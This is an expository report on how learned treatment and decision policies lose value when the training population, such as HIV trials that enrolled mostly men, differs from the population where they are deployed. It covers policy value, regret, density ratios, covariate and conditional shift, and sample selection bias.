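# How learned decision policies fail when the training population differs from the population where they are deployed

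## Decision policies and the two populations

A decision policy is a rule that maps the recorded facts about a person to an action, or to a probability of an action, such as whether to prescribe a drug, release a defendant or grant a loan. The rule is learned from data on people who have already received one of the possible actions, called the training population. The target population is the people on whom a hospital, court or bank then uses the rule. A policy's value is an average over people, so the best policy for the training population can be mediocre or harmful in a target population with different members.

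HIV treatment is a well-studied case. Women and girls made up 53% of people living with HIV in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026), but trials of HIV drugs have mostly enrolled men. *A Systematic Review of the Inclusion (or Exclusion) of Women* (2016) found that women made up a median of 19.2% of participants across 387 studies of antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress the virus. In 18 large trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration after 2010, 15% of about 13,000 participants were female, according to aidsmap's *Not counted*. Suppose a research team uses one such trial to learn who should receive two drugs instead of one, and clinics then apply the rule to every patient with HIV. Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel use this as their leading example in *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) and warn that the resulting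 policy may be ineffective or harmful for its intended patients.

How unrepresentative the trials are depends on which population they are compared with. Women made up 11% of participants at the US sites of those 18 trials, compared with 19% of Americans with HIV, and the shortfall is much larger when compared with the worldwide figure. *Representation of Women and Pregnant Women in HIV Research*, a review of HIV studies of all kinds, found that women made up 33.1% of subjects in North America and Europe, where they were 25% of people with HIV. Across all regions, they made up 38.5% of subjects but half of the people with HIV, because so much of the research took place where most patients are men.

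### The value of a policy

Covariates, written X, are the recorded characteristics that a policy can use. For an HIV patient, they might include age, sex and the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood. The policy π gives a person with covariates x a probability π(x) of treatment, which is 0 or 1 for a fixed rule. Every person also has two potential outcomes, of which only one can be observed: Y(1), their outcome with treatment, and Y(0), their outcome without it. In this report, higher outcomes are better (Hatt and colleagues use the opposite sign).

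The average gain from treatment among people with the same covariates is the conditional treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The effect of choosing one treatment over another is distinct from the level of the outcome. *Risks of metabolic syndrome in the ADVANCE and NAMSAL trials* reports weight gain, a side effect, among people whom the ADVANCE trial randomly assigned to different HIV drugs. Two of the groups received treatments that differed only in whether they included dolutegravir or efavirenz. After 192 weeks, women had gained an average of 6.65 kg with dolutegravir and 5.01 kg with efavirenz, while men had gained 4.87 kg and 1.29 kg. Women gained more on either drug, but choosing dolutegravir over efavirenz added about 1.6 kg for women and 3.6 kg for men. These differences are rough because about four in ten participants had no body-mass measurement at week 192. A policy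 that aims to limit weight gain should be based on the differences between the drugs.

The conditional effect also determines whether it matters that a treatment rule was learned from data with few women. *Efficacy and Safety of Three Antiretroviral Regimens for Initial Treatment of HIV-1* reports a trial in which almost half the participants were women, and one regimen did better relative to its comparator in women than in men. A rule learned mostly from men could miss that difference. But *Impact of gender on response to highly active antiretroviral therapy*, a nationwide Danish cohort study, found no difference between the sexes in response to combination therapy. If the effect is the same for everyone, a trial of men can yield a good rule for women. Low enrollment of women is therefore a reason to check a policy, but it does not show that the policy fails.

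The value of a policy is the average outcome if everyone in a stated population were handled by it:

V(π) = E[π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0)]

The symbol E stands for an average over a particular population, and much of the trouble with learned policies comes from forgetting which one. The same policy π has a different value among trial participants than among all patients with HIV. In *Externally Valid Treatment Choice*, Adjaho and Christensen (2022) mark the population with a subscript, writing E_P for the population in the experiment and E_Q for a target population.

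A rearrangement of the formula is useful:

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)]

The term E[Y(0)] is the average outcome if nobody receives treatment, and no policy can change it. Policies differ only in the other term, the gain from treating the people they select. If any policy is allowed, the best one treats exactly those people whose conditional effect is positive. Some papers leave out E[Y(0)]. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), for example, defines a policy's value as its advantage over treating nobody. Two papers can therefore report different values for the same policy.

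### Learning a policy from records

The simplest policy follows from the last formula. *Policy Learning I*, an online teaching chapter, describes estimating the conditional effect from data and treating everyone whose estimated effect is above zero, or above the cost of treatment if there is one. Institutions often want a more constrained policy, such as a short decision tree that staff can explain. *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting* (Kallus, 2019) points out that they may also need a policy that ignores race, even though the analyst needs race to make sense of the records. In these cases, the analyst estimates the value of the permitted policies and picks the one with the highest estimate.

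A new policy's value is hard to estimate when the recorded decisions were made under a different policy, such as doctors' habits or random assignment in a trial. Estimating it from such records is called off-policy evaluation, and there are three standard ways to do it.

An outcome model predicts what would happen to each person under each action. The analyst fits one function m₁(x) to the outcomes of treated people and another, m₀(x), to those of untreated people, then averages the predictions for whichever action the new policy would take:

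average of π(Xᵢ)m₁(Xᵢ) + (1 − π(Xᵢ))m₀(Xᵢ)

If the model has the wrong shape, the estimate inherits the error.

Inverse-propensity weighting needs no model of outcomes. It keeps the people whose recorded action agrees with the new policy and gives more weight to those whose action was rarer among similar people under the old policy. If one in five patients of a certain kind received the drug, and the new policy would give it to all of them, each treated patient of that kind counts as five. In general, person i gets the weight wᵢ, the probability that the new policy would choose their recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy would, and the estimate is the average of wᵢYᵢ. When the old policy's probability is close to zero, a few people can dominate the estimate, so analysts often cap or rescale the weights.

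The doubly robust method starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct its mistakes:

average of π(Xᵢ)m₁(Xᵢ) + (1 − π(Xᵢ))m₀(Xᵢ) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − prediction for the recorded action)

With enough data the estimate comes out right if either the outcome model or the weights are right, hence the name.

All three methods assume consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap, none of which concerns a change of population. Consistency means that a person's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the action they received, which also rules out one patient's treatment affecting another's outcome. No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same covariates, the choice of action was unrelated to their potential outcomes. This fails if doctors gave the stronger drug to patients who looked frail in ways that nobody recorded. Overlap means that every relevant kind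 of person appears in the data under each action. A randomized trial satisfies the last two assumptions by design for the kinds of people it enrolls.

A trial does not secure overlap for the kinds of people it excludes. If it admits no pregnant women, its data include none under any treatment, and a policy that covers them relies on extrapolation. *Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) handles a milder version of the problem by narrowing the target population. It applies results from an HIV trial to a cohort of women, but only to those with CD4 counts below 800, the highest count in the trial. Kallus observes that poor overlap amounts to a population difference within a single dataset, because the analyst fits the outcome model for a drug on the kinds of people who tended to get it and then uses the model to predict outcomes for those who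 did not. A policy can therefore fail through extrapolation even when it is deployed in the population it was trained on.

Even when every assumption holds, the methods estimate a policy's value in the training population. That estimate applies to the target population only if the two populations are alike in the respects that affect the policy's value, or if the analyst knows how the mix of people differs and reweights the training records to match.

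### Risk scores and the policies that use them

Many deployed tools produce only a risk score, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis or that a borrower will default. The score becomes a policy once someone attaches a cutoff and an action to it, such as treating everyone above 50%. Changing the cutoff to 20% creates a different policy with a different value. A risk score also usually predicts an outcome under one course of action, while the best decision depends on the conditional effect. For example, treatment may be unable to help a patient at very high risk.

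Reports on risk scores mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random case (a person who has the event) above a random non-case, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

An invented example shows that AUROC can fall while a policy's value rises. Let the outcome be 1 for a person who stays well without treatment, 0 for one who has the event, and 0.5 for anyone treated, because the treatment always prevents the event but has side effects half as bad. The right policy treats people whose risk is above 50%. In the training population, half the people have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 90%, and the score equals each person's true risk. Its AUROC is 0.90 and the policy's value is 0.70. In the target population, half the people have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 20%, and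 the score is still correct. The AUROC falls to 0.60 because the risks are closer together. The policy correctly treats nobody, and its value rises to 0.85.

Suppose a change in the hospital's equipment adds 45 points to every score in the target population. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.60. But everyone is now above the cutoff and gets treated, so the policy's value drops to 0.50. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and covers all possible cutoffs, whereas a policy's value depends on who falls on each side of one cutoff and what the action does for them. *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* (2026) separates the two kinds of measure even for estimates of treatment effects, reporting both how well a method ranks patients by benefit and how much a policy of treating everyone with a positive estimate loses.

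### Drop, regret and optimism

Claims that a policy "fails" in a new population can refer to any of three quantities. Suppose, in another invented case, that the outcome is suppression of the virus. A policy scores 0.80 on its training records. Its true value is 0.76 in the training population and 0.66 in the target population, where the best available policy would achieve 0.68.

The value drops by 0.10 between the populations, but this may be weak evidence about the policy, since the baseline E[Y(0)] can fall regardless of the policy. In the 18 trials that aidsmap describes, women's odds of reaching an undetectable viral load within 48 weeks were 0.79 times those of men. Almost any policy would look worse in a group with more women, even one that picked the best drug for every patient.

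Regret is the shortfall from the best available policy in the same population, here 0.02. This is the loss that choosing a better policy could recover. Regret can be large even when there is no drop, if the target population offers gains that the policy misses. It also depends on which policies count as available. *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* measures regret against an ideal policy chosen with knowledge of every true effect. By that standard, a simple decision tree will usually show some regret in any population, including the one it was trained on.

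Optimism is the remaining 0.04, the gap between the score on the training records and the true value in the training population. A search over many policies favors those that fit chance features of the sample, so the chosen policy's score on that sample is too high. To correct this, *Policy Learning I* fits the policy on one part of the data and scores it on another, which removes the bias but leaves the noise. In the chapter's simulated example, no policy can be worth more than 0.125 in the population, yet the first estimate from 500 held-out people is 0.161. Attributing the whole gap between 0.80 and 0.66 to the new population overstates the drop by almost half.

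### How the populations can differ, and what evidence can show

In covariate shift, the two populations have different mixes of covariates, but people with the same covariates and action have the same distribution of outcomes in both. In conditional shift, that distribution differs between the populations. Selection bias arises when entry into the training data depends on characteristics or outcomes that matter for the decision, and it can produce either kind of shift.

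The HIV case could involve any of these. If the women in a trial respond as other women do but there are too few of them, the problem is covariate shift. If the women who enroll take their pills more reliably and nobody records this, women with the same covariates will have different outcomes in ordinary clinics. Adjaho and Christensen list further causes, including the artificial conditions of experiments and the delay between collecting data and using the policy. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) considers conditional shift the harder problem. When standards of care change, an old model can rank patients wrongly even if their recorded covariates are the same, and reweighting by covariates does not fix this.

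Evidence about these failures comes from mathematical results, simulations and real data. Mathematical results show what follows from stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In a simulation, the researcher specifies both potential outcomes for every person and can therefore compute regret in the target population exactly, but also chooses the size of the shift. Real data seldom make this computation possible. Hatt and colleagues could not calculate the value of their policies for the wider HIV population from real trial data, and instead reported what share of patients the policies would treat.

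Randomized experiments repeated at several sites come closest to a direct test, because an analyst can learn a policy at one site and measure its value at another without worrying about confounding. Sites tend to differ in several ways at once, though, so a loss in value is easier to measure than to explain. Studies of clinical tools at new hospitals examine real deployment, but those that report only AUROC measure how well a tool ranks patients, not the value of the resulting decisions. Records of bail, lending and hiring cover very large numbers of decisions but lack outcomes for many of the people who were turned down. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Tests with users can directly measure how people fare with a system. To attribute a poor result to a difference in population, researchers also need to know whose data trained the system and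 compare the result with the system's performance for people like those in the training data.

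## When a change of population changes which policy is best

A different mix of people usually changes a policy's value. It less often changes which policy is best, and only then would choosing another policy help. Suppose members of group A gain 2 points from a treatment on average, and members of group B lose 3. Group A makes up 90% of the training population but only 40% of the target population. The table gives each policy's gain over treating nobody.

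| Policy | Gain in the training population | Gain in the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0 |
| Treat A only | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Treat B only | −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 | −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

Treating only group A is best in both populations, although its average gain falls from 1.8 to 0.8. If the clinic must treat either everyone or no one, treating everyone is best in the training population but leaves the target population worse off by 1.0 on average. The average gain from treating everyone is 2 − 5b, where b is group B's share of the population, so the policy becomes harmful once that share exceeds 40%.

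### The density ratio

An analyst can express a policy's value in the target population as an average over the training population. Let Yᵖⁱ, written Y^π below, be a person's outcome when policy π chooses their action. Let p(z) and q(z) be the shares of people of kind z in the training and target populations, where a kind includes both the covariates and the potential outcomes. Multiplying and dividing by p(z) gives

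V_Q(π) = Σ q(z)Y^π(z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z)/p(z)] · Y^π(z) = E_P[R·Y^π]

The density ratio R = q(z)/p(z) is how many times as common a kind of person is in the target population as in the training population. In the example, R is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for group A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for group B. Weighting the training population by these ratios gives 0.9 × 0.44 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 × 3 = −1.0 for treating all, as in the table. Hatt and colleagues use the general version of this identity, which also covers continuous characteristics. The ratio is defined only if every kind of person in the target population also exists in the training population.

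Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, split the ratio into two factors:

R = [q(x)/p(x)] × [q(y₀, y₁ | x)/p(y₀, y₁ | x)]

The factor q(x)/p(x) measures how the two populations differ in their mix of covariates. The other factor measures how potential outcomes differ between people in the two populations who have the same covariates. Under covariate shift this second factor equals 1, so an analyst can estimate R from a sample of target covariates, without target outcomes. Under conditional shift, R also depends on how people in the target population respond, and the training records contain no information about that.

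Because R averages 1 over the training population, the change in a policy's value is a covariance:

V_Q(π) − V_P(π) = E_P[(R − 1)Y^π] = Cov_P(R, Y^π)

Hatt and colleagues go too far in inferring from R ≠ 1 that a policy's value differs between the two populations. The value differs only if the people who are more common in the target population have better or worse outcomes than average under the policy. If the target population has twice as many left-handed patients but handedness is unrelated to outcomes, the value stays the same.

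For choosing between policies, the difference in their values matters more. Under covariate shift it is

V_Q(π) − V_Q(π′) = E_P[R · (π(X) − π′(X)) · τ(X)]

Only people whom the two policies treat differently contribute to this average. "Treat all" and "treat A only" differ only in group B, which treatment always harms, so "treat all" cannot do better under any mix of the groups. "Treat all" and "treat nobody" differ in both groups. Treatment helps group A and harms group B, so which of these two policies is better depends on the groups' relative sizes.

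### Two sources of regret

Let π̂ be the policy that an analyst learns, π_P the best available policy in the training population, and π_Q the best available one in the target population. The regret of π̂ in the target population splits into two parts:

V_Q(π_Q) − V_Q(π̂) = [V_Q(π_Q) − V_Q(π_P)] + [V_Q(π_P) − V_Q(π̂)]

The left bracket is the targeting loss, which is the value lost by optimizing for the wrong population. It would remain even if the analyst had unlimited training records. For the clinic that must treat everyone alike, it is 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0.

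The right bracket is the estimation loss, which comes from learning on a limited sample. More training records reduce the number of mistakes, but how much each mistake adds to the loss depends on the target population. The estimation loss can also be negative. For example, if noisy data led the clinic to treat nobody, the estimation loss would exactly cancel the targeting loss.

Neither part includes the loss from having a limited choice of policies. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between the best policy in a limited class and the best policy of any kind as a separate, systematic error. In the example's target population, the clinic loses 0.8 because it cannot treat the groups differently, even if it correctly chooses to treat nobody.

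### Why the best policy can survive covariate shift

The best unrestricted policy decides separately for each kind of person, using the sign of the conditional effect τ(x), so it does not depend on how many people of each kind there are.

Kallus extends this to restricted policy classes, such as short decision trees. Kallus proves that if the class contains a policy that picks the best action for every kind of person, then reweighting the covariates with positive weights doesn't change which policies in the class are best.

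The proof is short for two actions. Compared with an unrestricted optimum, a policy π falls short in the reweighted population by

E_P[w(X) · |τ(X)| · (probability that π picks the worse action for X)]

No value in this average can be negative, so the average is zero only if π practically never picks the worse action for anyone with a nonzero effect. Positive weights change the size of the shortfalls but not which ones are zero. A policy with no shortfall in one population therefore has none in the other, and the targeting loss is zero.

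If some weights are zero, the old best policy is still best, but policies that make mistakes only about people missing from the target population now tie with it. If the target population contains kinds of people absent from the training population, no weighting of the training population can represent them. The result also assumes that the conditional effects are the same in both populations, and it applies to the policies' true values, not to estimates of them.

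It also applies only to methods that maximize the policy's value. Suppose the true effect is a curve that crosses zero at x = 1. The analyst fits a straight line to it and treats everyone for whom the line is above zero. The best policy is a simple cutoff at 1, but the line may cross zero somewhere else, and the crossing point changes with the mix of people. Kallus warns that a badly specified effect model can give the wrong policy even in the training population, because the analyst has minimized prediction error instead of the loss from wrong decisions.

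Mo and colleagues make the same observation about unrestricted policies, but they study restricted classes, where the best policy can depend on the mix of people. They therefore choose the policy with the highest value under its least favorable mix. Kallus instead reasons that if every mix leads to the same best policy, the analyst can learn from the most convenient one, giving more weight to the kinds of patients whom doctors have treated both ways.

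Kallus (2020), in *Rejoinder*, calls his own approach optimistic and that of Mo, Qi and Liu pessimistic. Mo, Qi and Liu (2021), in *Rejoinder*, attribute the disagreement to Kallus's assumption that the policy class contains a policy that is optimal among all policies, whereas their method is for classes that do not. Whether a class contains such a policy depends on the shape of the conditional effect and on which rules the institution will accept.

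Kallus concedes that reweighting can change the chosen policy when the policy class does not contain the unrestricted optimum. He still recommends reweighting because the population that supplied the records is rarely the one where the policy will be used. This argument is reasonable when the target population is unknown, but much weaker when the analyst has a sample of target covariates and could optimize for the target population directly, an option Kallus also acknowledges.

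### Rules that are too simple, and budgets

A simple rule often has to make the same choice for people who need different ones. The clinic that must treat everyone alike is the extreme case. The best such rule favors whichever group is larger or has more at stake, so a new mix of people can change which group it should favor.

Mo and colleagues construct a less obvious example. People have two covariates, X₁ and X₂, and the effect of treatment is X₂ − X₁³ + 2X₁. Both covariates average 0 in the training population, but in the target population they average 1.47 and 1.96. The rule must be linear, meaning that it separates the people it treats from those it doesn't with a straight line. Its score is the average outcome under the rule minus the average outcome under its exact opposite. The best linear rule for the training population scores 1.00 there but 0.29 in the target population, where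 the best linear rule scores 5.31.

Because the rule was fitted to 10,000 simulated people, nearly all of this is targeting loss. The rule also does worse than treating nobody, which scores 2.69 because treatment changes the outcome in the target population by −2.69 on average. The best linear rule for the training population treats people whose X₂ exceeds roughly half of X₁, which covers almost nine in ten people in the target population. Most of the harm is to people with high values of both covariates. The rule treats them because their X₂ is high, but the harm from treatment grows with the cube of X₁ and usually outweighs the benefit. Such people are rare in the training population, so treating them wrongly has little effect on the rule's score there. A curved rule that treated people only when the effect was positive would be best in both populations.

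Covariate shift can also change which policy is best when the policy is a cutoff on a risk score. Suppose the patients with a score of 60% include older patients, who gain 2 from treatment, and younger patients, who lose 1. If half of the patients with that score are older, treating them all gains 0.5 on average. If only a fifth are older, treating them all loses 0.4 on average. This can happen even when the score is a perfectly accurate measure of risk in both populations, because people with the same risk can need different decisions. A ban on using race or sex creates the same problem if the treatment effect varies with the banned characteristic and the other covariates do not capture the difference.

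A fixed budget also rules out treating everyone who would benefit. Suppose a clinic can treat 20% of its patients, and in the training population 20% gain 5 points from treatment and everyone else gains 1. The best policy is to treat those who gain 5. If only 10% of the target population gain 5, the same rule leaves half the places empty and forgoes an average of 0.1 points per patient across the population. If 40% gain 5, it selects twice as many people as the clinic can treat. Ranking patients by conditional effect is right in all three cases, but the clinic has to reset the cutoff for each population.

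Unlike a cap on the number of treatments, a cost per treatment does not make the best unrestricted policy depend on the mix of people. If a treatment costs the equivalent of 2 points, the best policy is to treat everyone for whom the effect is above 2, and the clinic can make that decision for each person separately.

### Too few records of the right people

Even when the best policy stays the same, the analyst has to find it from a limited sample. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020) derive the smallest error that a well-behaved estimator of a policy's value in the target population can achieve in large samples, in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*. Their formula multiplies the noise in each training outcome by the square of the density ratio, so a few heavily weighted people can account for most of the uncertainty.

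In the two-group example, 1,000 training records include about 900 from group A and 100 from group B. An estimate for the target population gives the average of the 900 a weight of 0.4 and the average of the 100 a weight of 0.6. If individual outcomes have variance σ² in both groups, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × (0.4²/900 + 0.6²/100) ≈ σ²/265

The 1,000 records therefore give as much information about the target average as 265 records drawn directly from the target population. This number, the effective sample size, also equals 1,000 divided by the average squared density ratio, which is 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 6² ≈ 3.78. The effective sample size accounts for noise in the outcomes but not for uncertainty about the weights.

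The effective sample size describes how well an analyst can estimate a policy's value. The analyst's choice of policy for group B depends on the 100 records from that group, whatever their weights. Suppose a random half of those people received the treatment, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10. The estimated effect for group B then has a standard error of 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2. The true effect of −3 is 1.5 standard errors below zero, so about 7% of the time the estimate is positive and the analyst wrongly treats group B. This mistake lowers the average outcome by 0.3 in the training population and by 1.8 in the target population.

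That sixfold increase equals the largest density ratio. In general, when the policy class contains a policy that is optimal among all possible policies, a policy's regret in the target population is at most the largest density ratio times its regret in the training population. Kallus gives a version of this bound but considers it too loose to describe how his reweighted policies perform.

Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, show that it can be nearly exact. They consider a policy that treats everyone with a covariate above some cutoff, where the best cutoff is the point at which the effect crosses zero. If the analyst misses that point by a small distance d, the loss is approximately

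½ × (density of people at the best cutoff) × (slope of the effect there) × d²

The slope and the distance are the same in both populations, so the ratio of the two regrets equals the density ratio at the cutoff. If people near the cutoff are six times as common in the target population, a slightly misplaced cutoff causes six times as much regret there. Even large changes in the number of people far from the cutoff hardly matter, because a small error in the cutoff does not affect their treatment.

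Kallus replies that a misplaced cutoff is the underlying problem in any population, so the analyst should learn from whichever mix of people locates it most accurately. When he reran three of Li and colleagues' simulated scenarios, reweighting toward people with good overlap raised average regret from 0.005 to 0.012 in one, lowered it from 0.033 to 0.007 in another and made little difference in the third. No weighting scheme usable in practice did well in all three, so the simulations do not show which mix to prefer.

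When some kinds of people are rare in the training data, the analyst must extrapolate, as with poor overlap. A linear or other parametric model extends the pattern found among common kinds of people to the rare ones, and a flexible model has few similar records to learn from. For a population divided into known groups, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* derives an error bound to which the smallest groups contribute most if the models improve with data at the same rate in every group. The paper recommends collecting more records from those groups.

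When a kind of person is absent from the training population, computing the density ratio requires dividing by zero. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, a later version of the paper cited earlier, give a hypothetical example about cash payments to improve children's schooling. Every family in the experiment lives 1 or 2 miles from school, but 80% of families in a poorer target country live 10 miles away. Reweighting the experimental data cannot show whether payments help those distant families. The best unrestricted policy for the experiment could assign them payments or not, because that choice affects no one in the data.

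The density ratio also ignores how different the common and rare kinds of people are from each other. Adjaho and Christensen compare two target populations with an experiment in which 10% of families live 1 mile from school, 80% live 2 miles away and 10% live 10 miles away. In one target population 80% of families live 1 mile away, and in the other 80% live 10 miles away. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure calculated from density ratios, is 1.456 for both. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far characteristics would have to move on average to turn one population into the other, is 0.7 miles for the first and 5.6 miles for the second. The difference between 1 mile and 10 matters if an analyst must extrapolate from nearby families to distant ones.

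### When similar people respond differently

Covariate shift becomes conditional shift if the characteristic that matters is missing from the records. Suppose the effect of treatment depends on the covariates x and on an unrecorded characteristic u. The conditional effect that an analyst can estimate is an average over u:

τ_P(x) = Σ P(u | x) τ(x, u)

If people with the same x have a different mix of u in the target population, their conditional effect also differs, even though each individual responds as a similar individual would have in the training population. In the two-group example, an analyst who does not know anyone's group finds an effect of 1.5 in the training population, but the effect in the target population is −1.0. This change of population is conditional shift when the data do not record the group. If they did, it would be covariate shift, and a good policy would remain good.

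Conditional shift can reverse the best action in any policy class, however flexible. Imagine that the mix of covariates stays the same but every conditional effect changes sign. The difference in value between any two policies is

E[(π(X) − π′(X)) · τ(X)]

and it changes sign as well. The whole ranking turns upside down, and the best policy in the class becomes the worst. The training records would look the same if the effects had not changed, so no method can detect the reversal from them. A more flexible policy only follows the wrong signs more closely. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume that potential outcomes are independent of the population once the covariates are known. The assumption is plausible only if the covariates include everything that affects outcomes and differs between the populations.

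Such a complete reversal is extreme, and many conditional shifts don't change the best policy. For example, each person's outcome may worsen by the same amount with or without treatment, which leaves the treatment effects unchanged. Mo and colleagues note that the effects may also change as long as they keep their signs. If patients at a new hospital get half the benefit that similar patients got in the trial, the treatment is still worth giving to the same people. The change in the size of the effect acts like another positive weight, so Kallus's argument still applies to a class that contains an unrestricted optimum. The best simple rule can still change, because a change in the size of the effects can alter the balance between the people a rule helps and those it harms.

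Adjaho and Christensen prove that ranking policies by worst-case value can give the same order as ranking them by value in the training population, but this result is less reassuring than it appears. They keep the covariates fixed and allow outcomes to move by up to ε on average, in any direction and with no lower limit. The least favorable change for each policy lowers outcomes under the actions that policy chooses by the full ε on average. Every policy's worst-case value is therefore exactly ε below its value in the training population, so the ranking stays the same.

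This protects a policy's rank only when each policy faces its own worst case, but all policies face the same target population. Suppose the groups keep their training shares, but members of group B who receive the treatment now do 4 points better than before. Group B is 10% of the population, so outcomes have moved by at most 0.4 on average. The treatment now helps group B by 1 point, so treating everyone gains 1.9, more than the 1.8 from treating only group A. Yet treating only group A still ranks higher by worst-case value for a shift of 0.4, with 1.4 against 1.1 for treating everyone.

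Analysts have to judge how much outcomes may shift. Adjaho and Christensen discuss an experiment in which business training raised the profits of Kenyan firms by 157 shillings after one year. Because profits of untrained firms drifted by about 13 shillings a year, Adjaho and Christensen suggest allowing for a shift of about 50 shillings over four years. A shift of that size cannot make the average effect negative. It could still reverse the effect for some kinds of firms, because an average shift of 50 shillings across all firms could come from a shift of 500 shillings in a tenth of them.

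A policy is also vulnerable if people's recorded covariates change but their response to treatment does not. Someone just below a cutoff might move above it because a new clinic measures blood pressure differently. The policy is safer when people near the boundary between treating and not treating have little to gain or lose from treatment. Adjaho and Christensen compare two invented populations in which the same rule is best and has the same value, but in one of them, people with large gains or losses are closer to the boundary. As the allowed shift grows from zero, the rule's worst-case value falls twice as fast in that population, and it eventually drops below the worst-case values of treating everyone and treating nobody.

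### Can an optimal policy do arbitrarily badly?

According to *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, a policy optimal for the training population "may incur arbitrarily poor performance" in a deployment population with different covariates. This seems to contradict Kallus's result, but whether it does depends on what "optimal" and "performance" mean.

A policy that is optimal in the training population among all possible policies has no regret under covariate shift, provided that every kind of person in the target population also exists in the training population. Its gain over treating nobody is the share of people with positive treatment effects multiplied by the average of τ(X) among them, which cannot be negative. It is also at least as good as treating everyone. Its average outcome can be very low if the target population is very sick, but so can that of any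 other policy.

A policy that is optimal in training only among a restricted class of policies can do great harm in another population. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the training population and loses 100 points from treatment, while everyone else, group A, gains 2. A clinic that must treat everyone or no one should treat everyone, for an average gain of 0.98 points. In a target population that is 99% group B, the same policy loses about 99 points on average. If group B is rarer in training, its losses can be larger and treating everyone will still be the best policy there, so the possible harm in the target population has no upper limit.

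If outcomes lie within a range of M points, as the paper assumes in its theorems, regret cannot exceed M. If no kind of person is more than c times as common in the target population as in the training population, the harm from treating people who should be left alone is at most c times what it was in training. In the original two-group example, group B is six times as common in the target population, so the harm "treat all" does to that group rises from 0.3 points to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, which is exactly the limit for c = 6.

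The paper's faster learning guarantees assume that the policy class contains an unrestricted optimum. Such a policy makes the best choice for everyone in every population under consideration, so worst-case and ordinary training both aim for it. Any advantage of worst-case training must then come from smaller or less harmful estimation errors. Kallus asks when a worst-case objective leads to a different policy at all, and notes that subtracting the same penalty from every policy's value would not change which policy is best. In Adjaho and Christensen's result for shifts in outcomes, the penalty is the same for every policy. For shifts in covariates, worst-case training can aim for a different policy only if the class lacks an unrestricted optimum, as in the linear example of Mo and colleagues.

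## How people go missing from training data

The density ratio measures how two populations differ, but not how the difference arose. Often the training population is a part of the target population, such as the patients who joined a trial or the applicants who received a loan. Let S equal 1 for members of the target population who enter the training data and 0 for everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the share of people of kind z in the training population is

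p(z) = q(z) · P(S = 1 | z) / P(S = 1)

where q(z) is their share of the target population. Rearranging gives the density ratio q(z)/p(z). Hatt and colleagues state it as their Proposition 1, describing each person by covariates X, treatment T and outcome Y:

R = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | X, T, Y)

A person's weight is the average chance of entering the data divided by the chance for people with the same record. People who are half as likely as average to enter count twice. Only relative chances matter, so a trial that enrolls one patient in a thousand needs no correction if every patient was equally likely to join.

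### What entry depends on

When entry into the training data depends only on recorded covariates, it produces covariate shift, which an analyst can correct with a sample of covariates from the target population. Suppose half of all patients are women, and a trial enrolls 10% of women and 30% of men. The overall enrollment rate is 20%, so each woman in the trial gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and each man 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. The analyst can compute the same weights without knowing the enrollment rates by dividing each group's share of the target population by its share of the trial. Women make up 50% of the target population and 25% of the trial, so their weight is 0.5/0.25 = 2.

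Unrecorded traits produce conditional shift when they affect both who enters the training data and their outcomes. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) gives the example of antidepressant trials, which rely on volunteers, so their findings may not apply to people who would not volunteer.

Whether patients appear in the data can also depend on their outcomes. Suppose a drug has no effect, and half of all patients recover with or without it. Suppose also that half of the treated patients who do not recover stop attending the clinic, and the records omit them. Of every 100 treated patients, the records then contain 50 who recovered and 25 who did not, so the drug appears to raise the recovery rate from 50% to 67%. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the patients go missing after treatment.

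An analyst who has only the training data cannot detect selection on unrecorded traits or on outcomes. Estimating P(S = 1 | X, T, Y) requires records of people with S = 0, who are missing from the training data. A sample of covariates from the target population shows how the chance of entering the training data varies with X, but not how it varies among people with the same X.

### A treatment that helps the people who enroll

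Suppose half of the target population is frail and half is robust, and nobody records which. Everyone's outcome is 0 without treatment. With treatment, it is 1 for robust people and −2 for frail people, so treating everyone changes the average outcome by 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

In a population that is half robust and half frail, a treatment raises each robust person's outcome by 1 and lowers each frail person's by 2. If robust people enter a trial with probability 90% and frail people with probability 10%, the trial population is 90% robust, and treatment raises its average outcome by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. A team that learns a policy from the trial will recommend the treatment, even though treating the whole population would lower its average outcome by 0.5.

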